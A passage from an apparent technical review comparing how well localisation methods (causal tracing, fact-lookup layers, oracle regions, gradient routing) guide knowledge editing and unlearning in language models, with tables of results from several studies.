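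The outcome in this table is the rewrite score, so the table shows how well edits succeed on the concentrated facts, not whether concentration limits side effects. Testing the latter would require comparing side effects between the concentrated facts and the rest, and the published tables don't include that comparison.

The same data could have supported a test of whether concentration is related to damage. With groups of 74 and 578 facts, a standard test would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference in neighbourhood score of about a third of a standard deviation. Scoring all 652 facts by normalised entropy, without a cut-off, would be more sensitive, with the same chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.11 between concentration and damage.

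Such a comparison would also have to account for the model's confidence in each fact. In four newer models, Park and Jo found a higher tracing peak for the third of facts answered most confidently than for the third answered least confidently. If facts the model answers confidently are also easier or harder to edit cleanly, concentration could appear to predict damage even if the two are otherwise unrelated.

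### Why edits work where tracing finds little

Hase and colleagues hypothesise that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." A transformer builds up information about the subject gradually, and an edit at one layer can outweigh the contributions of five or ten other layers, earlier or later. Tracing would then show where the model happens to recall the old fact, while an edit's success would depend on where a new contribution can outweigh the existing ones.

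They point out a difficulty with their own idea. Swapping the layers of a transformer badly damages it, so later layers must depend on receiving the right information at the right stage. This makes it surprising that a fact can enter the running vector at almost any layer. They leave explaining this to future work.

On this view, the traces correctly describe where the model carries information about a fact, but where to intervene is a separate question. Tracing also helped identify the last subject token as a good place for ROME to edit, although the evidence for that choice again consists of averages.

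If the hypothesis is correct, a successful edit is also weak evidence for a claimed location, since edits at nearly every layer would succeed. A later blog post, *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examines how strong this evidence is.

### Other prompts and newer models

The 2023 experiments used two older models and short English prompts about simple relations. The researchers warn that larger models and other kinds of knowledge may behave differently.

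The short prompts may matter because a trace can depend on the wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring localisation and editing, traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with "is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with a third wording. Rewording the prompt also moved the trace for the Space Needle from layer 18 to layer 14. These are only two facts, but if such shifts are common, one trace per fact is a noisy measurement. Noise weakens any correlation with editing results, though it would not by itself turn a strong positive correlation into a slightly negative one.

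Many researchers have since stopped relying on tracing to choose layers. Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, made 1,000 separate edits at every layer of Llama 3 8B and found layer 1 best overall (counting from 0). They ran no traces, but those in *Moir* for the closely related Llama 3.1 8B peak at layer 4. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) also chose its layers by measured performance, which for GPT-J led to layers 2 to 4 instead of the layers 3 to 8 used in the original MEMIT study.

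How well tracing and editing agree across layers also varies between models. Park and Jo applied a four-layer edit at different depths in two diffusion language models and compared its average success with the average tracing effect. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working in layers with weak tracing effects. This is probably not due to a faulty trace, because two other localisation methods ranked Dream's layers almost the same way as tracing did (correlation 0.98 for each). Both models' results are averages over facts, so even the high correlation in LLaDA doesn't show that tracing can pick the right layer for a particular fact.

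Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, measured the gain from picking the right layer for each fact. They edited GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B at every layer, using the corrected version of ROME, and compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for the whole dataset. On CounterFact, using the single layer lowered editing accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points. The largest reported loss was 7.6 points, for Gemma 3 on a dataset of biographies. Because the comparison picks each fact's best layer after seeing the results, these losses are an upper limit on how much a perfect localisation measure could improve editing accuracy, and on most datasets that limit was very low.

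They also compared the layer that tracing selects for a whole dataset with the average of three randomly chosen layers. The table shows results on zsRE. The last two columns cover unrelated questions and give the share of the model's token predictions that the edit did not change.

| Model | Success, traced layer | Success, random layers | Unchanged, traced layer | Unchanged, random layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
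| GPT-2 XL | 0.967 | 0.854 | 0.961 | 0.970 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.959 | 0.958 | 0.992 | 0.989 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.858 | 0.820 | 0.942 | 0.799 |

Gemma 3 gives the strongest support here for editing the layer that tracing identifies. Editing that layer preserved 14 points more of the unrelated predictions than editing random layers did, with slightly higher success. But one bad layer among the three random ones could produce much of that gap, and side effects barely differed in the other two models. The layer that Datta and colleagues chose with their own gradient method had far higher success in Gemma 3 (0.954) but preserved much less (0.774), so part of the traced layer's advantage may come from weaker edits.

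Other results fit this trade-off. Editing the last layer of GPT-2 XL best preserved other answers on all five datasets, most likely because edits there barely work. Park and Jo did not use side effects to choose layers because edits to the layers with the fewest side effects tended to be too weak.

Results are also mixed for a version of Gemma 3 that processes images as well as text. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared layers chosen by tracing with the last three layers. On the standard test of side effects, the traced layers scored 96.8 and the last three scored 96.4. On a more demanding test, the traced layers scored 17.4 and the last three scored 19.8.

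None of these studies repeats the fact-by-fact regression on a newer model. Datta and colleagues cite a follow-up that confirms its result on additional models, but it is Peter Hase's own 2024 doctoral thesis, so it isn't an independent replication.

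## Editing the layers that look facts up, in Gemma and Llama models

In GPT-J, the tracing effect at a layer hardly predicted how well an edit there would work. Guo and colleagues think this is because of the kind of localisation used, and that edits work better in the layers where a model looks a fact up.

Localisation by output tracing, as in causal tracing and attribution patching, scores a component by its effect on the model's final answer. Fact lookup localisation instead searches for the MLP layers that add a subject's attributes to the running vector, even if those layers barely affect the answer directly.

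According to earlier studies that Guo and colleagues build on, a model completes the prompt "Fact: Walter Payton plays the sport of" in two steps. Early MLP layers look up the information "football" and add it to the vector at the athlete's name. Later attention heads and MLP layers copy it to the end of the prompt and turn it into a word, which is called attribute extraction. The answer depends on both steps, so output tracing can favour either. If an edit changes only the extraction, "football" is still present at the name, and a differently worded prompt may extract it through other components. Editing the lookup layers should prevent "football" from being added to the vector in the first place.

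By this argument, lookup edits should hold up across different prompts. They won't necessarily have fewer side effects, because the same layers presumably also look up facts about other athletes and all the model's other facts about Payton.

### Finding the lookup layers

The sports dataset contains 1,567 athletes, each of whom plays one of three sports. To find the lookup layers, the researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict an athlete's sport from the activations after a given layer. The probes' accuracy rose steeply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B, and between layers 2 and 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3 8B. The researchers took the MLP layers in these ranges as the lookup layers. Some attention heads above layer 2 also affected how the model represented the sport, but they left these out because earlier work attributed the lookup mainly to MLP layers.

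CounterFact has too many possible answers for such probes, so for those facts the researchers used two rounds of path patching:

1. They corrupted the direct path from each attention head and MLP layer to the output, and measured the change in the logit difference. Components with a large direct effect count as extraction components.
2. They corrupted only the paths from each MLP layer to those extraction components. MLP layers that changed the logit difference by more than 0.02 count as lookup layers.

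Both rounds still measure the final answer, so for CounterFact the two kinds of localisation differ mainly in which paths they include.

In Gemma-2-9B, the lookup layers for CounterFact were layers 3 to 5, 7 to 10 and 14 to 17. These 11 of the model's 42 MLP layers contain over a billion weights, so this localisation is far from concentrated. The weights selected by output tracing were quite different. The set from attribution patching included six of the ten extraction MLP layers but only one of the 11 lookup layers. The set from causal tracing included three extraction layers and four lookup layers.

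### Training equally many weights

Guo and colleagues edited 16 or 64 facts at a time, and in one task changed the sport of every athlete who played basketball, baseball or football to golf. Unlike ROME, their method is ordinary training with a loss made of three parts:

$$L = a\,L_{\text{new}} + b\,L_{\text{keep}} + c\,L_{\text{text}}$$

The coefficients $a$, $b$ and $c$ set how much each part counts. The first part trains the model to give the new answers. The second trains it to keep giving the right answers to other facts in the same dataset, and the third to keep predicting ordinary text. The training therefore works against side effects directly, wherever the edit is. The researchers restricted it to one of these sets of weights:

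- the lookup MLP layers
- the components that causal tracing or attribution patching scored highest, with or without attention heads
- randomly chosen components, or randomly chosen MLP layers
- all MLP layers
- the whole model.

The lookup, output tracing and random sets contained the same number of weights, so comparing them directly tests the confinement question. The comparison is slightly uneven, though, because the researchers tuned the learning rate (the size of each training step) only for the lookup layers, causal tracing and the whole model. The random MLP layers, for example, used the rate tuned for the lookup layers.

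### Side effects on other facts and general knowledge

The first version of the study, from October 2024, has the fullest figures. The table covers two edits, one changing every basketball player's sport to golf in Gemma-7B and the other changing 16 CounterFact facts in Gemma-2-9B. Both edits worked on the original prompts whichever set of weights was edited, with the models giving the old answer at most 3.5 per cent of the time. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

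| Trained weights | Other athletes (Gemma-7B) | MMLU (Gemma-7B) | Other facts (Gemma-2-9B) | MMLU (Gemma-2-9B) | Neighbourhood (Gemma-2-9B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 97.3 | 61.0 | 96.5 | 69.1 | 73.3 |
| Causal tracing | 100.0 | 61.4 | 97.3 | 69.2 | 73.6 |
| Attribution patching | 100.0 | 61.1 | 97.4 | 69.1 | 68.1 |
| Random components | 100.0 | 61.1 | 97.9 | 69.0 | 75.7 |
| All MLP layers | 94.6 | 57.1 | 92.7 | 68.8 | 72.5 |
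| Whole model | 99.5 | 56.5 | 92.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 |

On these tests, editing the lookup layers was no safer than editing the same number of random weights. Editing random components preserved slightly more of the other facts in both models and gave a higher neighbourhood score, with almost the same MMLU results. The differences are small. If the test used all ten of CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts per fact, the 2.4-point difference in neighbourhood score is about four prompts out of 160.

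Gemma-7B scored 4.5 points higher on MMLU when only the lookup layers were edited than when the whole model was, and Gemma-2-9B scored 4.5 points higher on other facts. An earlier workshop paper, *Robust Unlearning via Mechanistic Localizations*, also reports fewer side effects "compared to nonlocalized unlearning". But comparing localised with nonlocalised editing changes the number of trained weights as well as their location.

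The measured damage also depends on the learning rate. In the first version's sports experiments, Guo and colleagues used the same rate for every set of weights. When they later tuned the rates for editing 64 athletes in Gemma-7B, the old rate was still the best for the lookup layers, but the best rate for the whole model was five times lower. The first version therefore probably exaggerated the damage from training the whole model. The later version reports a full sweep of learning rates for editing 16 CounterFact facts in Gemma-7B. The table shows the percentage of other facts that the model still answered correctly.

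| Learning rate | Lookup layers | Causal tracing | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000002 | 86.9 | 84.9 | 98.2 |
| 0.000005 | 98.0 | 98.2 | 98.8 |
| 0.00001 | 97.5 | 98.4 | 89.2 |
| 0.00005 | 82.2 | 84.6 | 9.2 |
| 0.0001 | 69.8 | 69.7 | 9.4 |

A learning rate of 0.000005 gave the best overall results for all three, with edits succeeding at least 99.9 per cent of the time. At that rate, training the whole model preserved as many other facts as training only the lookup layers. Training fewer weights protected the model when the rate was too high, but training the weights chosen by causal tracing gave the same protection.

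The later version averages most results over the three models. On the original prompt format, edits to each set of weights preserved other facts about equally well. The lookup edits had the best neighbourhood results, but only by a small margin, and the neighbourhood test doesn't detect changes to some third answer.

Neither version tests other properties of the edited subjects, such as which team an athlete played for. This is a serious gap because ROME did much of its damage to such properties, and editing a layer that adds many attributes to a name is likely to damage them too.

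### Other question formats and retraining

The lookup edits had a much clearer advantage in robustness. The next table shows how often the models still gave the old answer after the same two edits, so lower is better. The multiple-choice questions had four options.

| Trained weights | Multiple choice, basketball to golf | Multiple choice, CounterFact | Paraphrases, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|
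| Lookup layers | 25.7 | 29.5 | 3.5 |
| Causal tracing | 86.6 | 48.1 | 3.2 |
| Attribution patching | 81.5 | 94.4 | 28.6 |
| Random components | 83.9 | 65.1 | 15.9 |
| All MLP layers | 36.3 | 39.0 | 8.3 |
| Whole model | 37.6 | 41.1 | 10.4 |

After the basketball edit guided by output tracing, the model no longer completed the training prompt with "basketball", but it still picked basketball from a list more than 80 per cent of the time. For CounterFact, the old answer came up less often when the edited set of weights included more lookup layers: 94.4 per cent of the time with one (attribution patching), 48.1 per cent with four (causal tracing) and 29.5 per cent with all 11. The lookup hypothesis predicts this order, but the comparison covers only three sets of weights.

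In the later version, the researchers edited models to associate individual athletes with a new sport. On multiple-choice questions, models with lookup edits chose the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than models with any other edit. When the researchers changed all the athletes in one sport to golf, the lookup edits did only slightly better than the others.

The edits to random components left the old answer in place on most multiple-choice questions. They changed less in the model, which may be why they disturbed so few other facts. The lookup edits changed the answer far more generally while losing one to three percentage points on other facts. That is a better trade-off, even though the edits weren't narrower. Neither version compares side effects between edits that do equally well on multiple-choice questions, which would be a direct test.

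The researchers also tested whether retraining would restore the old facts. Their test follows the reasoning in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* that if an edit has removed a set of independent facts, retraining the model on some of them shouldn't restore the others. They retrained edited models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63 per cent of the held-out facts after causal tracing edits and about 20 per cent after lookup edits. Guessing among three sports would give 33 per cent. The test was informative only when the edits targeted individual athletes. When they targeted a whole sport, the athletes used for retraining revealed the sport of the rest, and with CounterFact no model recovered more than 7 per cent of the held-out facts.

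Probes gave similar results. In models edited with output tracing, probes on some early layers could still identify the old sport almost perfectly. They were much less accurate after lookup edits. Part of this difference is due to where the edits were made, since an edit in a late layer can't change the activations in earlier layers.

### The mechanism or the choice of layers

The advantage of the lookup edits could come from the lookup mechanism, or simply from editing MLP layers at a favourable depth. The first version of the paper has no baseline that edits random MLP layers. The later version adds one, and the lookup layers still gave the best multiple-choice results, with the largest margin on CounterFact. This is the best evidence that the analysis found something more specific than a general benefit from training MLP layers.

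The other robustness tests separate the two less well. The later version describes random MLP layers, random components, all MLP layers and the whole model as "competitive" with the lookup layers in the retraining test, so the gap between 63 and 20 per cent is mostly due to output tracing doing badly. In Gemma-2-9B, random MLP layers, all MLP layers and the whole model were also competitive when probes were used to look for the old sport.

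Random MLP layers are also an imperfect control for depth, because they can come from anywhere in the model. The lookup layers for sports form one early block, and those for CounterFact in Gemma-2-9B all lie in the lower half, which contains ten other MLP layers (0 to 2, 6, 11 to 13 and 18 to 20, counting from 0). Training those ten would show whether the lookup analysis adds anything to a rule such as "edit early MLP layers". *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) takes another approach, using models in which it is known where the facts are stored.

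The study doesn't address the narrowness question, because it chose one set of layers for a whole group of facts and never compared concentrated facts with spread-out ones. The closest experiment edited 64 CounterFact facts in four batches of 16, because different facts may sit in different layers. These edits held up slightly better on multiple-choice questions than edits to all 64 facts at once, but the batches also received twice as many training steps in total.

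### Tests with other methods and behaviours

Several of the newer studies below test related claims, but none repeats the comparison between lookup layers and random MLP layers. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used output-based searches to find circuits. They compared three approaches: training the located components, training an equal number of random components with the same proportions of attention and MLP weights, and training the whole model. For arithmetic in Mistral-7B, training the located components had no substantial advantage over training the random ones. The test of side effects was weak because accuracy on OpenBookQA, the task the model was supposed to retain, stayed between 24 and 27 per cent for both sets, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among its four options.

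They also compared unlearning a body of knowledge with unlearning a skill. The knowledge was hazardous biology, tested by the WMDP-Bio benchmark, and the skill was induction, which means continuing a repeated pattern. They measured forgetting as the error rate on the unlearned task and retention as accuracy on OpenBookQA.

| Trained weights | WMDP-Bio, forgetting | WMDP-Bio, retention | Induction, forgetting | Induction, retention |
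|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 68.5 | 46.7 | 87.3 | 32.4 |
| Random components | 71.6 | 44.1 | 95.2 | 35.9 |
| Located components | 73.6 | 45.7 | 95.5 | 36.7 |

For biological knowledge, editing the located components improved forgetting by 2.0 points and retention by 1.6 compared with editing random ones. For the skill, the gains were 0.3 and 0.8. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that skills rely mostly on attention components and shift to other components during training, so localisation done beforehand becomes inaccurate. Factual knowledge, they argue, relies more on MLP layers and stays in the same components. If so, the results for athletes and CounterFact come from the kind of task where localisation works best, and even there the gain in retention may be small.

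The best depth for an edit also varies with the task and the method. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* compared layers in Llama 3.1 8B while keeping the number of trained weights roughly equal. Early layers were best for attaching meanings to words, but other layers were better for other kinds of learning. Two unlearning studies got better results from editing late layers. In *GROM* (2026), editing early layers destroyed the model's general usefulness, while a band of late layers chosen by attribution scores did best on all four benchmarks. A random set of the same number of layers did worse on every benchmark, by margins ranging from 0.042 to a complete collapse. This is evidence for localisation when the number of edited layers is held equal, though only one random set was tested. *Less is More* (2026), which used a different training objective,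 found early and middle layers ineffective for suppressing knowledge in a small Llama model and edited late layers instead.

*TULIP* (2026) chooses a layer separately for each input. Adding this step to existing unlearning methods improved all of them. Most of the comparisons don't isolate the choice of layer, but RMU already worked at a single fixed layer. It preserved general ability but forgot little, and choosing the layer per input made it forget more. This is evidence that localisation helps edits succeed, in contrast to the GPT-J results, but it doesn't show that the edits had fewer side effects. Cheng (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, found that examples that are easy to unlearn rely on short pathways in early and middle layers, while hard ones rely on longer pathways near the output. Editing the lookup layers might therefore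 work less well on the hard examples.

Editing some facts may require changing attention weights. In *AI Engram* (2026), an unlearning method applied to Llama 3.2 1B failed completely when it skipped the query and key matrices of the attention blocks and one of the MLP matrices. General ability was almost perfectly preserved, which is expected when an edit has no effect. Questions that combine several facts may also need edits in more places. In *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) improved the answers to such questions by editing deep MLP layers as well as shallow ones.

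Hand-made localisation is harder to extend to behaviours that have no subject to look up. The sports probes needed a few fixed categories, and the path patching needed a right and a wrong answer. For truthfulness, *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* used probes to select 16 attention heads and optimised an edit to their activations. The edit worked as well as could be expected, but so did the best edits to randomly chosen heads, and editing a single head was enough to match fine-tuning the entire model.

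## Models in which the storage location is known

When an edit to located weights does no better than an edit to random ones, either the location doesn't matter or the localisation method picked the wrong weights. These explanations are hard to tell apart in an ordinary model because nobody knows where it stores a fact. Some researchers therefore choose the location themselves. During training, they let a new piece of knowledge change only certain weights, called an oracle region, and they later edit only those weights.

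Two experiments of this kind seem to disagree. Lee and colleagues found no benefit from editing the oracle region instead of other weights. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) found that editing the oracle region removed knowledge more cleanly than existing methods did.

### Unlearning fictitious authors

Lee and colleagues used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about authors who don't exist, so no model could have learned the answers earlier. They wanted Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B to forget 400 of the answers and keep the other 3,600. Their unit of location was the value vector, meaning the weights that carry the output of one hidden unit in an MLP block into the running vector. The experiment had three steps:

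1. Train all the weights on the 3,600 questions to keep. The result has never seen the other 400, which is what perfect unlearning would achieve.
2. Pick 10 per cent of the value vectors at random as the oracle region. Train the model on the 400 questions, changing only those vectors.
3. Pick another 10 per cent at random from the remaining vectors. Starting from the model in step 2, unlearn the 400 answers twice, once by changing the oracle region and once by changing the other set.

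Both edits start from the same model, use the same objective and change the same number of weights, so comparing them tests the confinement question directly. The regions are large, though. In Llama 3.1 8B, a tenth of the value vectors is about 46,000, containing nearly 190 million weights.

Unlearning usually reduces retention, so two edits can be hard to rank. If one removes 60 per cent of the unwanted answers and keeps 90 per cent of the others, and another removes 80 per cent and keeps 70 per cent, neither is clearly better. Lee and colleagues therefore compared whole curves of retention against forgetting. They measured how strongly a model has memorised an answer by its extraction strength, the share of the answer that the model can complete when given the beginning. If the model needs the first three tokens of a ten-token answer to get the rest right, the extraction strength is 0.7.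 Retention is the average extraction strength on the questions to keep, and forgetting is 1 minus the average on the questions to forget.

To turn one edit into a curve, they mixed the weights from before unlearning, $\theta_{\text{before}}$, with those from after it:

$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 gives 21 models, each plotted as a point on a graph of retention against forgetting. The area under the curve is larger if retention falls less as forgetting rises. The table shows this area for four unlearning objectives. WGA and NPO make the unwanted answers less likely, DPO trains the model to prefer a version of "I don't know", and RMU scrambles the model's internal activations on the unwanted questions.

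| Objective | Llama, oracle region | Llama, random vectors | OLMo, oracle region | OLMo, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

The oracle region did better in four of the eight comparisons and worse in the other four. A second score, which measures forgetting when the model's general usefulness has dropped to 95 per cent of its starting value, was just as mixed. None of the 16 differences was statistically significant over five random seeds (p = 0.31 to 0.72). A repeat with made-up personal records from another dataset, LUME, also showed no significant difference (0.482 for the oracle region and 0.473 for random vectors, p = 0.44).

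Five seeds are too few to rule out a small benefit. The standard deviation of the area across seeds was typically about 0.017, so an ordinary comparison of two groups of five would reliably detect only differences of about 0.03 or more. But changing the objective moved the area by as much as 0.2 in OLMo, so any benefit from the location is probably small by comparison.

Lee and colleagues also tested three published localisation methods on models that had learned all 4,000 answers in the usual way, with every weight free to change. One method, Activations, scores a value vector by the size of its contribution to the answer. MemFlex and WAGLE use gradients and try to avoid weights that matter for the retained data. With the NPO objective and the top 10 per cent of vectors, random selection beat all three:

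| Selection | Llama, area | OLMo, area |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| Activations | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |

In two follow-up tests, with fewer vectors and with RMU, WAGLE had a slightly larger area than random selection (by 0.005 each time) but did worse on the second score. None of the three methods is a form of activation patching, so the comparison doesn't test causal tracing. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) reports a similar result for forgetting in image classifiers, where weights that a saliency score picked for a class did about as well as random sets of the same size.

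### How other weights can undo the same change

Editing weights that never learned the unwanted answers can remove those answers as well as editing the weights that did. An MLP block's output is the sum of its value vectors, each multiplied by the activation of its hidden unit. Suppose an invented block has three hidden units, and training on an unwanted fact added a vector $d$ to the first value vector. The three activations are 1, 2 and 1 on a prompt about this fact, and 1, 1 and 2 on a prompt about a fact to keep. The training therefore shifted the output by $d$ on both prompts.

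Subtracting $d$ from the first value vector reverses this exactly. But subtracting $d/3$ from each of the other two vectors has the same effect:

$$2\cdot\frac{d}{3} + 1\cdot\frac{d}{3} = d \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1\cdot\frac{d}{3} + 2\cdot\frac{d}{3} = d$$

The two edits differ only on prompts with other patterns of activation. The more vectors an editor can change, the more prompts such a substitute can match. The random sets in Llama averaged over 1,400 vectors per layer.

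Lee and colleagues found something close to this in the real model. They suspected that the usual objectives make poor use of the oracle region. The perfect edit is to return the region's weights to their values from step 1, but the objectives don't specify that target. They therefore trained every MLP block to reproduce the outputs of the step 1 model. Results with random sets of vectors were about as good as with the oracle region, so a vague objective can't be the whole explanation.

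In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, optimised edits to random attention heads often did as well as edits to the 16 heads that probes had linked to truthfulness. Wang and Veitch had first tried a simpler edit, which adds a fixed vector to each head's output. With this method, editing the located heads was far better than editing random sets of 16 at making answers both truthful and informative (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). However, the vectors come from the same activations as the probes, which may favour the heads that the probes picked.

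Wang and Veitch also optimised edits to 24 random heads, one at a time. Edits to five of these heads matched fine-tuning the whole model, though none of the five had done well in the probes. The located heads kept a slight advantage only on multiple-choice scores. This isn't an oracle experiment, because nobody knows where this model stores truthfulness, or whether it stores it in any one place. The result bears mainly on whether localisation predicts an edit's success, and it shows that a gap between located and random parts can come from a weak editing method.

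### Personal records in scattered weights

Boglioni and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on the personal details of invented people. They divided 1,200 profiles into six groups and gave each group its own 5 per cent of the eligible weights, chosen at random from the attention and MLP blocks. The eligible weights excluded the last two layers, among other parts. During training, text about a person changed only the weights of that person's group, while ordinary text changed all the weights. Three groups held the records to forget, and the other three held the records to keep. The oracle region consists of the forget groups' weights, which make up 15 per cent of the eligible weights.

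With smaller regions of only 1 or 2 per cent of the weights per group, neither model memorised the details well enough to be useful.

Because the researchers knew the storage region, they could check whether existing unlearning methods change the weights in it. They gave each weight a score based on how much, or in which direction, unlearning had changed it. Localisation precision is the probability that a random weight inside the region scores higher than a random weight outside it. A method that treats both groups alike gets 0.5, and one that separates them perfectly gets 1. The researchers tried several ways of scoring the weights and reported the best result for each method.

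The experiments compared three existing methods with the paper's own, OracleGrad. AlphaEdit is an editor from the same family as ROME, MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to train, and SimNPO trains the model to make the unwanted answers less likely. OracleGrad lowers the probability of the unwanted answers, raises that of the retained ones and changes only weights in the oracle region. The table shows the results when the 7B model had to forget email addresses and keep another kind of detail about other people. All columns except the last are percentages or percentage points.

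| Method | Unwanted answers, tokens still right | Retained answers, tokens right | Retained answers, probability | Change in MMLU | Localisation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 37.1 | 69.2 | 1.5 | +0.2 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 1.6 | 100.0 | 0.0 | -1.5 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 9.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | -28.8 | 0.512 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6 | 100.0 | 99.9 | -1.5 | 0.911 |

Only OracleGrad did well in every column. SimNPO also kept the retained details but badly damaged general knowledge. After MemFlex, each token of a retained answer was still the most probable one, but the probability of the whole answer had fallen to almost zero. In the 1B model, SimNPO and OracleGrad lowered MMLU by similar amounts (1.8 and 1.2 points), and OracleGrad's main advantage was removing more of the unwanted addresses.

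After unlearning, the researchers trained the models on other personal records to see whether the targeted details would come back. The fewest email addresses came back in the models treated with OracleGrad. SimNPO was as resistant as OracleGrad for phone and licence numbers, and the 7B model treated with MemFlex leaked no phone numbers.

Across both models and four kinds of personal detail, the existing methods had a precision of 0.500 to 0.516. OracleGrad reached at most 0.915. OracleGrad can't change weights outside the region, so it probably fell short of 1 because some weights inside the region hardly moved.

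The low scores of the existing methods count less against them than they seem to, because the random scattering put roughly the same share of every matrix inside the region. A method that selects whole layers or matrices therefore has almost no chance of scoring above 0.5 by its choice of location. The same would apply to causal tracing, which scores layers. Boglioni and colleagues did not run causal tracing, and relied on earlier work to choose the layers that AlphaEdit edits. They did check precision within the parts that AlphaEdit and MemFlex had edited, and it was no better.

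The results also do not show that OracleGrad did less damage because of where it edited. It differs from SimNPO in its objective and in the number of weights it changes. In the 7B model it also used half SimNPO's learning rate, and Guo and colleagues' experiments on lookup layers showed that training the whole model is especially harmful when the rate is too high. The obvious control would be to apply OracleGrad's objective to a random set of weights of the same size, but neither the main text nor the appendix reports one.

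The tests of side effects were also fairly easy. The retained records came from different people and always contained a different kind of detail from the one to be forgotten. The researchers chose this design because some methods did poorly when both sets contained the same kind of detail. The tests did not check whether a model that had forgotten a person's email address could still recall their birth city, even though all of a person's details were stored in the same weights.

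### Why the two results differ

The experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect the outcome:

| | Fictitious authors | Personal records |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of location | Whole value vectors in MLP blocks | Single weights in attention and MLP blocks |
| Oracle region | 10% of value vectors | 15% of eligible weights |
| Weights trained on the retained data | All, including the oracle region | A separate 15% |
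| Retained questions | Same kind, about other authors | Different kind of detail, about other people |
| Objective | Same for both edits | Different for each method |
| Compared with | Equally many random value vectors | Existing methods that change other numbers of weights |

Both results can be true. Lee and colleagues varied only the location of the edit and found no benefit. Boglioni and colleagues showed that an edit confined to the right weights can have few side effects, but they did not show that the same edit to other weights would have had more.

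If the missing control turned out worse, the most likely reason would be the separation of the retained data. In Lee and colleagues' models, the vectors in the oracle region had already been trained on the questions to keep, so changing them may damage those answers as much as changing any other vectors would. In the invented block with three units, both prompts activate the first unit, so subtracting too much from its value vector also spoils the retained answer. If the retained prompt did not activate that unit, no change to its value vector could harm the retained answer.

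Boglioni and colleagues moved their models closer to this second case by giving the retained records their own weights. The separation is incomplete, because ordinary text trained all the weights and every prompt still runs through all of them.

Storing the records in scattered weights is a less likely reason. In preliminary tests, Boglioni and colleagues stored the records in whole attention heads and MLP neurons instead, and the models memorised them about equally well. The researchers didn't report whether unlearning also worked equally well.

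Their models could be used to test the explanation by applying the same objective to three equally large sets of weights: those of the groups to forget, those of the groups to keep, and those that belong to no group. If separation is what matters, editing the first set should do the least damage and editing the second the most.

Even a clear result from these models might not carry over to ordinary ones. Lee and colleagues froze most of the network while it learned the unwanted answers, and they acknowledge that knowledge learned while all the weights can change may behave differently.

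### Confining knowledge during training

Boglioni and colleagues adapted their training method from work with the more practical aim of keeping unwanted knowledge in one part of a model from the start and then deleting that part. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the general technique. During training, a gradient determines how each weight should change after a piece of text. Gradient routing multiplies this gradient by a mask that depends on the text. A mask value of 0 blocks the update along that path, and a value of 1 leaves it unchanged. The whole network still helps predict the next word.

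In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories and tried to remove what it learned from stories about trees and forests. They added 64 neurons to the MLP block in each of five layers and routed the updates from typical words in those stories towards the new neurons. After training, they deleted the neurons and repaired the model with a few steps of training on other stories. Deletion had almost no effect in a control model with the same extra neurons but no routing, so the routing had put the knowledge in the new neurons. The routed model also got worse at the other stories, and this decline was larger when the researchers had routed more text.

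An experiment with a 0.7-billion-parameter model shows how much damage a deletion can do. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. After deleting the neurons, they trained the model briefly on ordinary web text to repair it, and then on two virology texts to see how much knowledge would return. The table shows how much the loss increased. A higher loss means the model predicts the text less well.

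| Text | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | +1.687 | +0.182 |
| Ordinary web text | +1.939 | +0.032 |

Immediately after the deletion, the model had been harmed more on ordinary text than on virology, even though the researchers had chosen the storage location themselves. The rest of the network had probably come to rely on the deleted neurons, which took part in processing every text. The removal looks selective only after the repair. It also affected more than the 20 routed words, since leaving them out of the measurement reduced the final virology figure only from 0.182 to 0.171.

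Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a variant that prepares the model for the deletion. Their method, selective gradient masking, treats three kinds of training text differently:

- Text on the unwanted subject changes only a set of dedicated weights.
- For a sample of other text, the dedicated weights are zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
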